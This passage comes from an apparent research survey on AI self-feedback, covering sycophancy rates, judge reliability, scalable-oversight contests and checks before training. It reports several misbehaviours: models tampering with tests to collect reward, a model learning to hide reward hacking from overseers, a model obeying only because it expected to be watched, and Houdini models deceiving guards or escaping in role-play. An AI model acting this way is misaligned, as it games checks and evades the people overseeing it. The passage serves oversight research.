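Larger instruction-tuned models gave way less often, both because their lead was larger and because the claim moved them less. Base models showed no clear trend. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the harm tended to be large in small models. This is the closest thing to a size threshold in the research on sycophancy, but it concerns instruction tuning in general, not AI feedback.

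The trend is different when the user objects after the model has answered. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models on 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer.

| Model | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
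|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

When the user objected without naming another answer, the larger Qwen and Llama models gave in more often than the smaller ones, as the 2022 result would suggest. When the user named a wrong answer, the larger model in each family gave in less often, although the difference in Qwen was small. Qwen3 0.6B's apparent firmness is therefore misleading, since it may repeat its last answer unless the user supplies another.

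Yao and colleagues offer a reason for such conflicting results. In five groups of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even the base models gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and they gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give up an answer in conversation came mostly from later training. Base models largely kept their answers after a plain objection, while every model with further training dropped them more often. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that base models generally gave in much less. Studies of model size can therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether the claim comes before or after the model's first answer.

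### Before and after AI feedback

Few studies have measured sycophancy before and after training on AI feedback, and none seems to have done so for a small model trained on its own verdicts. The best evidence is on OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs came largely from other models. The first row of the table is from Blank and colleagues, and the other rows are from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026).

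| Sycophantic behaviour | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer after an objection | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Drops a right answer after repeated rebuttals | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy on every test in OLMo, on only one in Tülu, and on none of the three in SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. In all three models, most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning. However, larger models had written many of the instruction-tuning examples, so some of it may have come from those models' earlier feedback training.

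Blank and colleagues traced the large rise in OLMo's sycophancy to its preference pairs. In about half of them, Qwen3 32B had written the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The pairs contained no obvious examples of a model giving way to a user, and preferred answers were no more agreeable than rejected ones. OLMo still learned to give way to plain objections, which the larger Qwen model does far more often than the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone brought the rate to 38.1%, and training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped brought it down to 0.6%. Even after the swap, OLMo gave way 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer.

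The comparison with Tülu is more informative because the researchers kept the model and the prompts the same. Tülu's original pairs, which a GPT model had judged, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. New pairs written by the two Qwen models raised it to 27.0%.

A judge's instructions can have a similar, though smaller, effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a language-model judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, one rubric rewarded it and another its opposite. The rubric for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

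After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The difference between the two sets of rubrics was only 0.3 percentage points at step 10, but by the end, training to show a value produced more sycophancy than training on the opposite rubric for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the difference varied. These results fit the theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which predicts that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-reward answers.

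The evidence does not establish that small models degenerate into sycophancy because of their size. In Tülu and Llama 3.2 3B, changing the preference pairs or the rubric changed how sycophantic the model became at the same model size. A small model might still be more at risk when it judges itself, because it is more likely to mistake agreement for quality, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

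## What the thresholds imply for overseeing stronger models

Self-feedback can become unreliable even after a model passes a capability threshold, because the tasks or the policy being trained can become too advanced for the judge to evaluate. Leading developers train large models on the models' own judgments, but they also base the judging partly on human labels or automatic checks. In contests where a weaker model oversaw a much stronger one, the oversight usually failed.

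The results from small models allow three readings:

- Larger models simply pass the threshold, so the failures disappear with scale.
- The threshold returns whenever the tasks outgrow the judge.
- Self-feedback is dependable only where something outside the model can check the answers.

### Larger models on harder tasks

Making a model larger often solves the problem when the task stays the same. In the puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues, models that trained on their own verdicts achieved 13% of the oracle's gain at 1 billion parameters and 87% at 12 billion. By 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using its main model, with voting, to give feedback on the model's own answers to open-ended questions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, about as high as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 89.6 with a majority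 vote over six verdicts.

The problem also occurs with mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even those with obvious flaws. Their own model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate judge easily found errors. They built it on a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Small models have the same fault on much easier tasks, so scale raised the threshold of difficulty at which the fault appears but did not eliminate it.

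Shao and colleagues fixed this by training the judge. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But the judge could still give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that wasn't there, so the researchers trained a second judge, also on expert ratings, to check whether the flaws in a critique were real. Adding the second judge's verdicts to the reward raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second judge was also used to measure this improvement, so the true gain may be smaller.

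The policy then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. A worthless proof therefore still earned 0.24 if the model assessed it accurately, but nothing if the model falsely claimed success. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own assessments.

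### When the policy outgrows its judge

Experiments in which Qwen-2 models judged one another suggested that stronger policies make errors that are harder to spot. Shao and colleagues saw this during training, when the improving policy wrote proofs whose flaws the judge could miss in a single attempt. They responded by using more computation for judging. The judge analysed each new proof many times, and the second judge checked every reported flaw. If the second judge confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

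In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. This is the best evidence that a judge can stay accurate as the policy it judges improves. It worked partly because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which may not be true of tasks such as giving advice.

### Oversight as a contest

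Scalable oversight means supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves, often with the help of weaker but trusted models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat it as a contest between a "Guard", which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a usually stronger "Houdini", which tries to escape detection. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are *E<sub>G</sub>* and *E<sub>H</sub>*, then

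$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one contest in 11.

The researchers compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They propose that skill at any game is flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line above it, and levels off once play is nearly perfect. A simple counting game showed all three stages. The minimum ability is a capability threshold, and it differs for each game. Passing it doesn't guarantee success, because the outcome depends on the difference between the two ratings.

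The table shows four more realistic games. The last column gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
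| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is the least encouraging of the four because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Mafia and Wargames, the Guards gained more from general ability but still usually lost, evidently because these games favour the Houdini at the start.

These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but the overseer has to win every one. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time. In games that strongly favour the Guard, and where both sides gain equally from general ability, the best plan uses about one step for every 174 points of difference. When the Houdini has the advantage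 even at equal ability, extra steps don't help.

The numbers are rough guides at best. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and models trained at length against one Guard might find better ways to deceive it. A Guard trained for its task, like DeepSeek's proof judge, might also do much better than these Guards, which were only prompted. The Backdoor Code results are less worrying than they look, because stronger Houdinis won more often only by producing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

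Engels and colleagues' results conditionally support the idea that the threshold returns. If judging improves faster with general ability than deception does, a later judge can be safer than an earlier one. Which improves faster depends on the task, so developers have to measure it.

### How many true labels a judge can replace

Overseers also need to know how often a stronger model is right, and a weak judge is little help with that. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study methods that correct a judge's bias. The judge scores many answers, experts provide true labels for a few of them, and the difference on those few is used to adjust the judge's average. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most a factor of

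$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the policy's answers. An evaluation that would need 1,000 true labels without a judge therefore needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge provides.

A judge can be good enough for filtering and still replace few labels. In terms of the acceptance rates used earlier,

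$$\rho^2 = J^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}$$

where *p* is the policy's accuracy and *a* the share of answers the judge accepts. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its *J* is 0.45, and filtering raises accuracy by more than 9 points. But ρ² is only 0.18, so the judge saves at most 18% of the labels.

In tests on MMLU and on chatbot comparisons, the possible savings were nearly always below a factor of two. The main exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than the task, or if the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the policy. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to a factor of four.

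Dorner and colleagues also show how a weak judge can give better models lower scores. Suppose the judge's own answers to yes/no questions serve as the answer key, and several stronger models are right wherever the judge is right. The models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where the key marks right answers as mistakes. The judge therefore ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy. Training a strong policy on this key would teach it the judge's errors.

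### What leading developers keep outside the loop

Several systems judge their own answers on tasks that have no automatic check. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Some rubrics set out general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. The model first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training it to judge, using its latest answers to tasks with verifiable results, so that its judgement would also improve on subjects such as creative writing.

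Whether it carries over is hard to measure. Kimi K2 won 85% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. But the 8-billion-parameter policy that learned to deceive its judges scored about 90% on the same part of the benchmark, so a high win rate there is weak evidence of quality.

DeepSeek went further with its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy judges its own outputs, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate and judge at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the scores as highly robust. DeepSeek still supplies rubrics and a small, diverse set of human annotations, and uses rules or test cases when a task is easy to verify. In Dash and colleagues' checklist experiments, a model serving as both policy and judge collapsed without safeguards, and labelled examples reduced the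 problem. DeepSeek's human annotations may therefore matter more than their small number suggests.

Other developers keep the judge separate from the policy. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. After the agent finishes, the judge can run checks on the machine before giving a verdict. The researchers trained the judge to match outcomes that a program could confirm, then froze it and used its verdicts to train the agent with GRPO. Freezing prevents the judge from becoming more lenient, but a policy can still exploit a flaw it already has. To find such flaws, *Reward Engine* (2026) searches for answers that fool a judge before using it, and retests every repair on all the earlier cases.

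These systems suggest that self-feedback needs some outside evidence, though not for every answer. Experts labelled only a sample of DeepSeek's proofs, and Kimi K2's verifiable tasks differ from the ones it judges alone. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that developers filter out poor critiques, use several different critics, and add outside validation where they can.

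An outside check is also reliable only if the policy cannot tamper with it. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B earned rewards for solving programming problems but could overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do this within about 100 steps in every run, and afterwards did it 79% of the time.

### Reward hacking in capable models

Greater capability has not ended reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the Google model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it.

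Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the grading affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. A judge that rewards or penalises a policy's reasoning can therefore teach the policy to hide its reward hacking from human overseers who read that reasoning.

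Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* found in experiments with planted loopholes that models took shortcuts more often as they grew more capable, even while they truly improved. Both findings can hold if capable models are better at finding loopholes but developers have trained the newest ones to avoid them. Tests for cheating can also miss methods that nobody has thought of.

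### What small models can and cannot show

Experiments on small models probably overstate how often self-feedback fails because of poor judging. Many of these models had trouble following the judge's instructions or formatting their verdicts correctly, problems a frontier model would not have on the same task. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved with practice at judging. On harder tasks, a frontier model's errors could resemble those of DeepSeek's untrained proof judge, which wrote fluent but overly generous verdicts.

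The same experiments can miss failures that take skill to hide. Overwriting a test function is easy to see in the code, and a policy that answers 0 to everything is even easier to notice. OpenAI has published subtler examples, in which an experimental model reasoned about how people might check its work. The model was told not to use code, considered using it anyway, and decided against it because "they will see I executed code". A test that measured only behaviour would have counted this as obedience, even though the model complied only because it expected someone to look.

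Small policies can be deceptive when training rewards deception, as the 8-billion-parameter policy with its invented rules showed. Small experiments are therefore good evidence for how a failure works, but the model sizes and step counts at which failures appear are much less likely to carry over to stronger models.

### Checks before training

A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether self-feedback is likely to help a particular model:

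1. Collect true labels for a few hundred of the policy's own answers.
2. Calculate *J* separately for each group of tasks.
3. If the method includes revision, measure the correction and corruption rates.
4. Train for a short time and repeat the measurements.
5. Decide in advance what result will stop the full run.

The first two steps need only simple counting. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and therefore *J*, from a small labelled set. The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 50 right answers and 60% of 50 wrong ones. The estimate of *J* is 0.2, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.38. With 200 answers of each kind, the interval narrows to between 0.11 and 0.29. Each group of tasks needs its own sample, because a judge can do well on average and still be worse than chance on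 one group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups.

Random samples rarely contain answers that a policy could exploit, so the developer should deliberately add some, such as near-empty responses and responses that claim to have checked the work. Correcting a judge's known bias does not always help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that removing a preference for long answers can backfire when longer answers really are better. Its method uses 40 true labels to decide whether to apply the correction.

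Correction and corruption rates show whether revision passes its break-even point. A strong policy makes few mistakes, so a random sample may contain too few wrong answers to measure the correction rate. The developer can label more answers until there are enough wrong ones, as long as they still estimate the policy's overall accuracy from the random sample.

The measurements to take during the short run depend on the training method. The Model Collapse Step of He and colleagues suits majority-vote rewards, and the accuracy gap between student and self-teacher suits self-distillation. With a separate or shared judge, the developer should compare the reward with true accuracy and recalculate *J* on the policy's new answers. A short run misses late failures, such as some of the collapses described earlier, which began only after 500 steps or more.

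The stopping rule covers that later period. For example, the developer could test the policy every 50 steps on 400 questions with known answers, and stop if the reward has risen while accuracy has fallen by more than 5 points, which is about the margin of error for a test of that size. The developer would then restore the best earlier version. The rule would not detect a decline in anything the questions don't cover, such as honesty or helpfulness.

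All five steps depend on true labels, which may not exist for the tasks where oversight matters most. The judge's acceptance rate cannot replace these labels because it depends on both the policy's accuracy and the judge's errors, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Suppose a judge accepts 66% of all answers. The policy might be right 30% of the time, with the judge accepting 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Or the policy might be right 70% of the time, with the judge accepting 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. *J* is 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second, but someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which case they are in.

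Developers can use substitutes, but each one leaves something out:

| Check | Substitute without true labels | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | Verdicts from several different models | Mistakes that the models share |
| *J* by task group | Easier problems with known answers, or planted errors | Failures on harder problems and on the policy's natural mistakes |
| Correction and corruption rates | How often revision changes an answer | Whether the change was a fix or a break |
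| Short diagnostic run | Changes in length, variety and agreement | Answers that become wrong without looking different |
| Stopping rule | A fall in the score from a judge not used in training | A policy that deceives both judges |

People can also read a sample of the answers, even when they cannot tell which are right. That is how researchers discovered the deception in the experiments with reasoning judges.
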